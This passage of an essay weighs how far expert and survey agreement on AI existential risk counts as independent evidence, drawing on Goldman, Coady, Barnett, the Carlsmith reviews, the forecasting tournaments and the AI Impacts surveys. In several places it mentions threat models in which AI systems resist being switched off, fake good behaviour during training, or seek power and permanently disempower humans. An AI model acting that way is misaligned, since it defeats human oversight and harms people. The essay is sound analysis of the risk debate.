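For example, suppose ten people forecast when transformative AI will arrive, and each forecast has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 10 years. If their errors were independent, the average would have a typical error of about 3 years. If each pair's errors had a correlation of 0.6, the ten would count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6 independent forecasters, and the average would have a typical error of 8 years. Adding a million more forecasters with the same correlation would reduce that only to about 7.7 years. But adding to the original ten one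 equally good forecaster whose errors were independent of theirs, and weighting that forecast to minimize the error, would reduce it to about 6.2 years.

Correlations this high are common among experts. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. All 13 had the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine.

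These figures are correlations between forecasts, which also resemble one another when the forecasters are right, so we cannot simply use them in the formula as correlations between errors. If the errors of the *Time* staff had a correlation of 0.60, the 13 people would count as about 1.6, and at 0.30 they would count as 2.8.

Broomell and Budescu modeled each expert's forecast as a weighted average of the available clues, plus random error. In their model, the correlation between the clues has an especially large effect on how closely experts agree. Experts who never speak to each other can still make similar mistakes if they use the same data and learned the same methods. Muehlhauser raised this kind of problem when he warned that well-known calculations of the brain's computing power might have influenced many experts' AI timelines.

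The formula is less reliable if forecasters sometimes make enormous errors. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared expert judgments with what later happened and found that extreme percentage errors were common enough to make averaging problematic. He also found that close agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. When experts' central estimates depended on one another, panels did worse on one measure of performance but better on another. Correlation limits what more forecasters can add, but a panel with low correlation is not necessarily good, because careless forecasters who make random mistakes will also have a low correlation.

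### Goldman's guru and his followers

Philosophers have debated whether a dependent opinion adds any evidence. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Alvin Goldman (2001) considered a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree. One way to choose is to count how many other experts take each side. Goldman argued that if one of the two is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, a novice who has already counted the guru's opinion should give the followers' agreement no further weight.

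He proved this with likelihood ratios. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman called someone who fails this test a non-discriminating reflector. Such a person need not copy everything. A follower who accepts 40% of the guru's true beliefs and 40% of the false ones has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.4 = 1, so their agreement adds no evidence. In the copying model above, this is a reader who checks so badly that *p* equals *q*.

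A person can pass Goldman's test by reaching the conclusion through a separate route, such as a different experiment. A person can also pass by hearing someone else's reasons, looking for objections the other person never considered, and agreeing only after finding answers to them. So a researcher who first read the AI risk argument in Bostrom's book can still add evidence. Stuart Russell, for example, knew Bostrom's paperclip argument but supported the concern about badly specified goals with his own reasoning about optimization.

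The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should treat experts as independent unless we have evidence that they are not. Goldman replied that people in the same field have very often been influenced by the same third expert, even if they have never influenced each other directly. This seems right for AI safety, where even people who have never met may have read Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

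Goldman accepted that the number of experts who agree can sometimes matter. Scientists usually have some reason to criticize one another, so it is reasonable to presume they are partly independent. If almost all of them agree, the novice may be right to follow them. But when opinion is more evenly divided, a smaller group can deserve more weight if its members are more reliable or more independent. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, Goldman would not tell a novice to side with them, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders than evolutionary scientists do.

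### Coady's meteorologist

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) argued that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain Coady's argument in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. People may repeat a meteorologist's forecast because they know the meteorologist has a good record. They could be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters, in which case a novice can learn something about the meteorologist from their trust.

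Invented numbers show how this could work. The novice thinks the meteorologist is equally likely to be a good forecaster, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. A forecast of a cold day then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A neighbor then repeats the forecast. The neighbor would repeat a good forecaster's prediction 90% of the time and a guesser's 30% of the time, and would otherwise say nothing.

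- If the day will be cold, the chance of both the forecast and the repetition is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.48.
- If it will not be cold, the chance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12.

The combined ratio is 4, so the neighbor's trust adds something even though the neighbor knows nothing about the weather. A second neighbor who judged the meteorologist separately would raise the ratio to about 6. But no number of neighbors could raise it above 9, the ratio for a meteorologist the novice knows is good, because even a good one is wrong a tenth of the time.

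Coady was therefore right that people who defer can add evidence. This may not refute Goldman, however, because the neighbor in the example repeats 69% of the correct forecasts of cold and 40% of the incorrect ones, and so passes Goldman's test. The neighbor distinguishes true forecasts from false ones indirectly, by distinguishing good forecasters from bad.

Some of the trust in Bostrom and MIRI may have been of this kind. Someone who accepts Bostrom's view of AI because his work on other subjects seemed careful gives others a reason to trust Bostrom, but no new reason to think that machines will resist being switched off. If Bostrom is wrong about that, that person will repeat his mistake.

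Coady also discussed *information cascades*, in which people who follow others' choices don't reveal their own evidence. Suppose people judge a claim one after another, each with private evidence that is right 80% of the time. Everyone can see the earlier judgments, and anyone whose evidence conflicts with a single earlier judgment follows their own evidence. If the first two people accept the claim, the third should accept it too, even if their own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The same is true for everyone after that. They are all reasoning well, but a thousand acceptances have a likelihood ratio of only 4 × 4 = 16, the same as the first two.

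### Lackey and Barnett on copying

Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that there is no good account of the kind of dependence that would make an opinion worthless. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) explains her argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer to a question. If Chad looked over the answer first, or at least considered whether Beth was good at logic, his agreement seems to add some support. If he copied blindly, Lackey agreed that his agreement adds none, but she thought this was because he had formed his belief irrationally, and she saw no need for a special principle about dependence.

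Barnett replied that such a principle is still necessary. In his main example, millions of people judge a chicken's sex from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. They are perfectly rational, and they may all have discovered the method separately. Once we know what one of them thinks, the others' opinions add no evidence, because they were certain to agree. If one person with an equally reliable method based on head movements disagrees with all of them, the chicken is as likely to be male as female.

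Barnett counts one opinion as completely dependent on another if we could have predicted it with certainty from the other in advance, whether or not one person influenced the other. Suppose Chad looks over Beth's answers before copying them. If we know that he never changes one, his agreement adds nothing. Now suppose he catches half of her mistakes and never spoils a correct answer. If Beth is right five times in six, her answer alone warrants 83% confidence. Chad's agreement raises the odds that she is right from 5:1 to 10:1, or 91%. If Chad had worked independently and been as good as Beth, their agreement would have raised the figure to 96%.

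Barnett treated Coady's kind of case similarly. If Chad copies Beth only after judging her reliable, we can learn of that judgment from his copying. If we already know about the judgment, the copying adds nothing, because we would have had the same reason to trust Beth if Chad had been ill on the day of the exam and copied nothing.

A person can also take their opinion from a group. Suppose Dawn asks three friends who work independently and adopts the majority's answer. If each friend is right five times in six, Dawn is right about 93% of the time, more often than any of them. But someone who already knows what the three friends think learns nothing more from Dawn's answer. A careful summary of expert opinion can be more reliable than any one expert without being an additional opinion.

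One of Barnett's cases is very close to what happened with AI risk. Beth invents an argument and Chad finds it convincing. How much his agreement adds depends on how likely he was to accept a good argument from Beth compared with a bad one. If Chad is an enthusiastic reader who would accept 90% of good arguments and 80% of bad ones, his agreement raises the odds that the argument is good by a factor of only 1.125. If he is a harsh critic who would accept 60% of good arguments and 15% of bad ones, the factor is 4.

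Agreement can even be worth more than it would be between independent people. If Beth and Chad have different strengths and rarely make mistakes about the same questions, they will seldom agree on a wrong answer. In Barnett's extreme case, at least one of them is always right, so whatever they agree on must be true. If a machine learning researcher who usually found fault with MIRI's reasoning accepted its argument that machines would resist interference, that would add more than the agreement of a researcher who usually sided with MIRI.

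*Value of independence between experts* (2024) gives a related reason to want varied experts: a group is less likely to accept a mistake if it examines a claim from a wider range of critical viewpoints. By this standard, ten people with different training who discuss an argument might check it better than ten very similar people who work alone. Discussion makes their final opinions less independent, but it can also help the group notice an error.

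### Common causes and misleading evidence

People who never copy one another may still share the same evidence, and that evidence can mislead them. The classic argument for trusting large groups is a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. If voters are independent given the truth, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

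*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) shows how much Condorcet's argument depends on the truth being the only thing that influences more than one voter. For example, sunny weather might make every juror more lenient. Then even if we already know the defendant is innocent, learning that one juror thinks so makes it more likely that the others do. We can restore independence by holding fixed everything the voters have in common, including their shared evidence, but then Condorcet's conclusion no longer follows.

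Dietrich and Spiekermann call a problem easy if the shared circumstances lead people toward the truth, and hard if they lead people away from it. Doctors relying on a pregnancy test face a hard problem if it gives a rare false negative, and consulting more doctors about the same result will not help. Under Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, the chance of a correct majority approaches the probability that the problem is easy as the group grows.

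Suppose 80% of problems are easy, and each voter is right 60% of the time on easy problems and 40% of the time on hard ones. A majority of 101 voters is then right about 79% of the time, and no larger group can do better than 80%. If a hidden flaw in *Superintelligence* misled most careful readers, AI risk would be one of the hard problems, and surveying more of the book's readers would not reveal the flaw. A new experiment might reveal it, because it would change the evidence they share.

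### Believers and sceptics

A shared source does not make a claim less likely to be true. If Bostrom's argument is sound, it remains sound however many people repeat it without checking. In the copying model, an agreeing reader's likelihood ratio never falls below 1 as long as readers who check are at least as likely to accept a true claim as a false one. A reader who is certain to repeat the source does not change the odds. The source itself still counts as evidence once, weighted by the strength of its arguments and its author's reliability.

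People who take their opinion from someone else can still be reliable. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, points out that students who adopt their teacher's opinion may be right more often than if they had judged for themselves, because the teacher may be better at assessing the arguments. But their opinions add no evidence to the teacher's. He gives an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while those from Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen did not believe that the students at each university had all reached the same conclusion independently, so Kelly would give less weight to the number of philosophers on each side.

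The same applies to researchers who dismiss AI risk. Many may have repeated Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, or learned from the same teachers that such worries were science fiction. If each sceptic had a 90% chance of repeating a common source, and otherwise checked as well as the readers above, ten sceptics would divide the odds by about 1.9, the same factor by which ten such believers would multiply them. Sceptics can also be more likely to speak up. In 2013 Karnofsky heard that some AI researchers avoided MIRI's topics for fear of looking unserious. If believers kept quiet for that reason, the doubts their colleagues expressed openly would have been weaker evidence than they seemed.

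Five people who each checked for themselves have a combined ratio of 4⁵ = 1,024, while twenty who probably repeated a source have a combined ratio of about 3.5. The five should therefore outweigh the twenty, whichever side they are on. In a real dispute, nobody can measure these probabilities so exactly. As Kelly puts it, "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", and people who wrongly assume independence will give too much weight to others' opinions and too little to the arguments.

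## Which later reports and surveys count as separate confirmation

Since 2016 many people have published their own estimates of AI risk, and some of them worked for Open Philanthropy or received its grants. A reader who already knows the argument can ask four questions about each new voice:

- Did this person hold the view before anyone funded them?
- Did the organizers choose their sample without regard to opinion?
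- Did this person bring evidence that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Karnofsky's advisers lacked?
- Would the organizers have published disagreement?

New evidence matters most because readers can examine it regardless of who funded it. The other questions matter more when someone offers only an opinion or a number.

A survey's result can depend heavily on who is sampled. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Both groups estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, while the researchers' median was 5%. The questions were worded slightly differently and AI had advanced between the two surveys, but much of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend such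 an event.

### The funder's own reports

By early 2019 Open Philanthropy was setting up a team to investigate the beliefs behind its AI program. The team wanted the reasoning to be clear enough that people who did not trust the staff could follow it and find mistakes. Because the team's members worked for the funder, their agreement alone adds almost no separate confirmation, though their calculations can add some.

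In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system. She then estimated when better algorithms, cheaper hardware and larger budgets would make this affordable, as Open Philanthropy explains in its guide to its staff's writing. Her median date was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022. Her method was closer to the brain-based forecasts that Muehlhauser and Karnofsky had mostly disregarded in 2016 than to the technical advisers' list of open problems. Since two quite different methods pointed to a substantial chance of transformative AI within decades, her report modestly supports the timeline, but it isn't evidence about whether such AI would be dangerous.

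In 2023 Tom Davidson, another member of the team, estimated how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. He gave about even odds that it would take less than three years. He worked from economic models and trends in computing, so his report is a partly separate reason to expect the fast transition that Good and Yudkowsky had predicted. But Karnofsky's case did not require a fast transition, so the report should mainly affect how much time a reader expects people to have to correct mistakes.

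Davidson had also argued, in 2021, that AI might raise economic growth in the richest countries from about 2% a year to ten times that by 2100. Economists reviewed that report, and Open Philanthropy published the skeptical reviews along with his replies. Open Philanthropy also says that it has no "institutional view" on AI and that its staff often disagree. Still, its guide presents the reports on risk as an explanation of why it funds this work, and a report that found the work unnecessary would not have served that purpose.

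### Carlsmith's report and its reviewers

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher on the same team, examined the danger itself in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he published as a draft in 2021. He put less emphasis than some earlier writers on machines that rapidly improve themselves, and tried not to assume that an AI system maximizes a score. But he regarded the report as an analysis of the "core argument" that had long motivated concern about misaligned AI. He was restating that argument so that people could test it.

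Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5% by 2070. Open Philanthropy then asked various people to review the draft. Carlsmith (2021) published the estimates of twelve reviewers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. An academic economist also wrote a review but did not want it published. Open Philanthropy later paid the company Good Judgment to collect reviews from 21 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions.

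The table gives Carlsmith's original estimates, the superforecasters' combined estimates, and those of two reviewers, Ben Garfinkel of FHI and Daniel Kokotajlo, who was more worried than most.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| People have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
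| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look useful | 40% | 58% | 15% | 75% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| They permanently take power from nearly everyone | 40% | 5% | 30% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 75% | 98% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 0.4% | 65% |

The overall estimates do not always equal the product of the probabilities given to the premises. The superforecasters' figures, for example, multiply to only about 0.2%. Kokotajlo and Nate Soares of MIRI worried that dividing an argument into many steps leads people to underestimate the overall probability, partly because they forget how much more likely a later step becomes if the earlier ones are true.

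The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from more than 77% (Soares) to 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad), with a median of about 3%. Seven of the twelve were below Carlsmith's 5%. If the reviewers had repeated what they read, their estimates would have been much closer together.

Even reviewers who gave the same total could disagree about the premises behind it. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both gave 2%. Wallace saw only a 10% chance that the systems would be feasible by 2070, but a 95% chance of enormous damage if the earlier premises were true. The engineer put these chances at 90% and 10%. Each rejected the other's main reason for doubt, which the shared 2% figure doesn't show.

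Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, made one of the more detailed objections. He expected competition to keep misaligned AI systems in check, as it does with powerful companies and countries. He thought a disaster would require either many systems coordinating to deceive people for a long time, or one system suddenly becoming far more capable than the rest. Carlsmith replied that AI systems might restrain one another and still leave people powerless, just as humans compete with one another but together have far more power than chimpanzees.

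This was a good reply to the objection, but it used the comparison with animals that Open Philanthropy's staff had credited to Yudkowsky and Bostrom in 2015. A reader who had already counted that comparison should not count it again.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% and called the figure much too low. MIRI had held this view long before Open Philanthropy existed, so its funding does not explain his agreement, but he isn't a new source either. Garfinkel's low estimate is more informative, since he worked at the institute that had done the most to spread the argument.

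Eight of the twelve reviewers put the risk at 2% or more, which supports the claim that it deserves study. The reviews do not support any particular estimate, but they give readers some reason to lower an estimate of 5%, which was Carlsmith's, or to raise one that was negligible.

By 2022, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to more than 10%. When the superforecasters later gave 1%, he did not move far toward their estimate because he did not find their written arguments persuasive. But he acknowledged that their lower numbers should make him less confident if higher ones would have made him more confident.

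### Prizes for disagreement

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy launched a contest for essays that could change its views on AI timelines or the risk of catastrophe. Schukraft reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest received 135 submissions. The six winning entries shared $225,000 and were, as a group, more skeptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy was.

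One of the two top prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for an argument about interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer soon or to kill them. If investors widely expected either, lenders would demand higher interest rates, after inflation, on long-term loans. Rates were not that high, so the three concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

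The other top prize went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable while their good behavior fails to keep up. The arguments the staff had taken from Yudkowsky and Bostrom included an analogy with evolution. David Wheaton estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems would, by default, learn to fake good behavior during training. Michael Cohen argued that systems trained to imitate people are probably safe.

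Zach Freitas-Groff and Alex Bates wrote about how to estimate the risk. Freitas-Groff looked for starting probabilities in broadly comparable cases, and Bates examined uncertainty about the premises. If there is a 10% chance that the risk is 50% and a 90% chance that it is close to zero, the average risk is about 5%, even though the danger is probably very small.

Open Philanthropy asked for challenges, so the number of skeptical winners is weak evidence of what most researchers think. The judges did not endorse everything in the essays, and Schukraft told commenters that the winning essays had not collectively changed the judges' views very much. The contest is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was willing to publicize disagreement, but it could not confirm the 2016 case.

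The essays can still affect a reader who finds their arguments convincing. The one on interest rates uses evidence from investors, most of whom had no connection to MIRI, FHI or Open Philanthropy and stood to lose money if they were wrong. However, this evidence is mainly about when AI will transform the economy, and investors may not have thought much about AI.

### Experts and superforecasters

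The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks from June to October 2022 to estimate the risks facing humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Open Philanthropy did not fund the tournament. In December 2022, after the tournament had ended, it recommended two grants totaling $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research. It then awarded the institute a $75,000 prize for the results, which Schukraft called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The prospect of future grants might have influenced the organizers, but they published a result unwelcome to the funder.

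The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6% and the chance of a lesser catastrophe at 20%. The median superforecaster put these chances at 1% and 9%. The two groups still disagreed after months of discussion, though one participant later wrote that members of their own subgroup hardly argued.

The superforecasters were selected for their accurate predictions, while many of the experts had chosen careers studying existential risk, so the experts' concern is less surprising than the superforecasters' skepticism. If the case for AI risk were as strong as its supporters believe, we would expect more superforecasters to accept it. Their skepticism should lower a reader's estimate of the risk, but by less than if they had each reached it independently, because they share training and habits of thought and may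 make the same mistakes.

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller follow-up to find out why people disagreed about AI. Eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven people concerned about the risk. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff and others in effective altruism recommended the experts who made up the concerned group. Because the organizers chose both groups for their opinions, the size of the initial disagreement is not evidence about experts in general.

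The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the skeptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, the same comparison that Open Philanthropy had traced to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The people recommended by the funder's network shared the funder's conclusion and one of its main reasons, so they should count as little more than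 one source.

The skeptics' agreement about AI's future abilities is stronger confirmation. They gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. They were chosen for their doubts about the danger, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate those abilities. But their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

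### Who has been right so far

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organizers reported that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four measures of AI ability, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

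That one result was about 3.7 times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters'. We cannot multiply the ratios for all four measures as if they were independent, because faster progress in general would raise every score. The ratios are still a reason to trust the experts more about the pace of AI, and to give less weight to skepticism based on expecting slow progress.

They do not show that the experts are right about catastrophe. The two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, and participants who made good short-term forecasts were no more or less worried about the long term than other participants.

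Epoch AI found something similar to the experts' advantage in a separate survey about 2025. Epoch described the typical forecaster as a junior AI professional who expected human-level machines by 2040 and thought these might have terrible consequences. The forecasters' median predictions for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Worry about AI does not prevent people from forecasting its progress well, but Epoch did not test their predictions of harm.

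More of the tournament's questions will close in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, so its result depends on one of the argument's original authors. The experts gave a 9% chance that he would, and the superforecasters 1%.

### Asking thousands of AI researchers

AI Impacts, which Open Philanthropy has funded since 2016, runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, conducted them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the 2024 results were coming soon, so the latest published survey is from 2023.

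*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers for that edition from 2,778 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. The researchers had invited everyone whose contact details they could find, about 20,000 people. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. This sampling method is much better than inviting people who attend conferences on the subject, as Müller and Bostrom largely did.

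The median researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%. Three versions of the question had medians of 5% or 10%. Among the 1,321 people who answered the version without a time limit, some gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

Only 15% of those invited took part. If everyone else would have answered zero, as few as 7.5% of all invitees would put the risk at 5% or more. It is very unlikely that everyone else would have answered zero, since most people could not have known that the survey covered extinction when they decided whether to open it. About 95% of those who answered a first question reached the end. Grace suspects that concerned researchers were somewhat more likely to respond, but only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

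Grace's best reply to the charge of bias is that respondents who had thought about these effects only a little or very little also gave a median of 5%, so committed believers did not produce the result. But this makes the number less informative about AI. Someone who has thought very little about a subject has probably not found new evidence about it, and may choose 5% just because it sounds small.

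Grace thinks the survey is unlikely to have favored its funders. She says that money for such work has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. Easy funding does give an organization less reason to please any one donor, but donors as a group could still introduce bias, since they may prefer to fund surveys about extinction over other surveys. Neither a wish to please donors nor the donors' choice of topic would explain why researchers with no grant from Open Philanthropy answered as they did.

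The timeline results depend heavily on wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, which is 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The date was 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, which sounds similar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites such framing effects as a weakness of expert surveys, and adds that researchers optimistic about AI's potential may be overrepresented. Experts also have no track record of predicting human-level AI.

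Many similar answers can add little evidence when they draw on the same sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their estimates. Developers train these models on overlapping collections of human writing, including much of the debate about AI risk, so the models don't count as 241 additional experts. To a lesser extent, the same problem affects surveys of people who have absorbed that debate.

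The 2023 survey should most affect readers who still believe Karnofsky's 2012 theory that AI researchers had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. If most researchers knew a decisive objection, half of those surveyed would not have put the risk at 5% or more. Readers who already accept that the field has no shared answer should find the 2016 case only slightly more convincing.

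### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters several times a year. In May and June 2026, it asked them about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030.

| Median expert's probability of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
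|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures separate how soon powerful AI will arrive from how dangerous it would be, two questions that most surveys combine. Someone who expects rapid progress can compare their view of the danger with the 10% figure. The panel's organizers have received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, but they have also published some of the best evidence against Open Philanthropy's views. People who agree to answer repeated questionnaires about AI may take its effects more seriously than their colleagues do, so the results should raise a skeptic's estimate only moderately.

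The panel also estimated the chance that AI will cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. The superforecasters put it at 70% and the experts at 62%. The superforecasters seem to accept that AI will cause serious accidents but doubt that these will grow into global catastrophes, much as they did when they reviewed Carlsmith's report. Their estimate is useful support for the early steps of the accident argument, since it comes from a group that largely rejects the argument's conclusion.

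METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters to predict how far AI might speed up its own development. The survey adds less confirmation because the sample was very small and METR itself grew out of Paul Christiano's organization.

### Garfinkel's criticism from inside FHI

Garfinkel, an FHI researcher, made an important criticism of the original agreement in 2020. He wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still considered AI safety a high priority. He recalled a time when people in effective altruism thought the risk was very high and all existing criticisms were weak.

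By 2020 many of them had become less certain, but Garfinkel did not think new evidence could fully explain the change. In 2018, for example, Christiano published an influential argument against a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and Garfinkel saw no clear reason why someone could not have written it in the mid-2000s. He concluded that people should have put more work into criticizing the classic arguments soon after Bostrom's book appeared, and that there had been "too much epistemic deference within the community".

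Wei Dai replied that he and others on LessWrong had noticed many of the problems years earlier. He was pessimistic about AI for reasons that the classic arguments did not fully capture. Garfinkel agreed that good critiques had existed for more than a decade, and said that the economist Robin Hanson and Katja Grace had written some of them. Grace's later surveys therefore come from someone who had criticized the argument and whom Open Philanthropy also funded.

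Another commenter remembered much more disagreement than Garfinkel did, and recalled staff at key organizations already saying by the summer of 2017 that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's model of AI risk had been replaced. But the commenter also remembered people in 2016 analyzing "brief, cryptic remarks" passed on thirdhand from a supposed authority, when they would have learned more from an online course in machine learning.

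The commenter attributed much of the later change to newcomers with a background in machine learning. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, corrected this, saying that he, Christiano and others had come from different fields and that he suspected they had all chosen machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. Researchers who rejected MIRI's methods but remained concerned about AI had evidently done some thinking of their own, so their agreement is stronger confirmation than that of people who accepted both the methods and the concern.

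Garfinkel's account is one person's memory, and he admitted it might be exaggerated. It is still a good reason to give less weight to how many people in effective altruism agreed with Bostrom between 2014 and about 2017. It weakens Karnofsky's own case less, because that case did not depend on a sudden jump in AI ability. Garfinkel also thought the community might have made roughly the right decisions about money and careers despite its mistakes, because so few people were working on AI risk at the time.

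### Agreement presented as independent support

Writers who cite several of these estimates together may count one source more than once, though this criticism is only partly right about most published examples.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a textbook chapter, cites "the substantial probability mass that knowledgeable experts place on catastrophic risks" as a reason to take those risks seriously. It gives a mean estimate of 14.4% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, along with estimates from well-known individuals, such as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%. Some of these figures come from Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI. The survey is separate evidence, though its mean suggests more worry among researchers than its median does. The individuals were not sampled from any population. People often become well known in this debate because they are concerned, and they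 have usually read one another's work, so the charge of double counting is fair for their estimates.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites the survey in Bostrom's book and then, "ten years later", the one by AI Impacts. Bostrom helped run the first, and an Open Philanthropy grantee ran the second. But the two surveys reached mostly different people, and very few of the 2,778 researchers in the second can have had any connection with FHI, so the second mostly counts as separate confirmation. The bigger problem is that the paper also presents a poll of readers of the website *Live Science* alongside these surveys, although its respondents were self-selected.

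Before a 2026 summit on existential risk, the organizers surveyed the leaders and prominent thinkers who would attend. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The organizers acknowledged that most such people had already concluded that the risks deserve attention. One commenter objected that if organizers invite people partly for their views and give them essays by leading members of the same circle before polling them, they will mostly hear those views again. Citing the 25% as outside confirmation of the 2016 case would count many of its supporters twice.

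The charge of double counting is strongest for a news report, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), which quoted Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano was one of Karnofsky's technical advisers in 2016, so a reader who has already counted the advisers' judgment would be counting him twice. His warning is new evidence only to the extent that it reflects what he has learned from AI systems since then.
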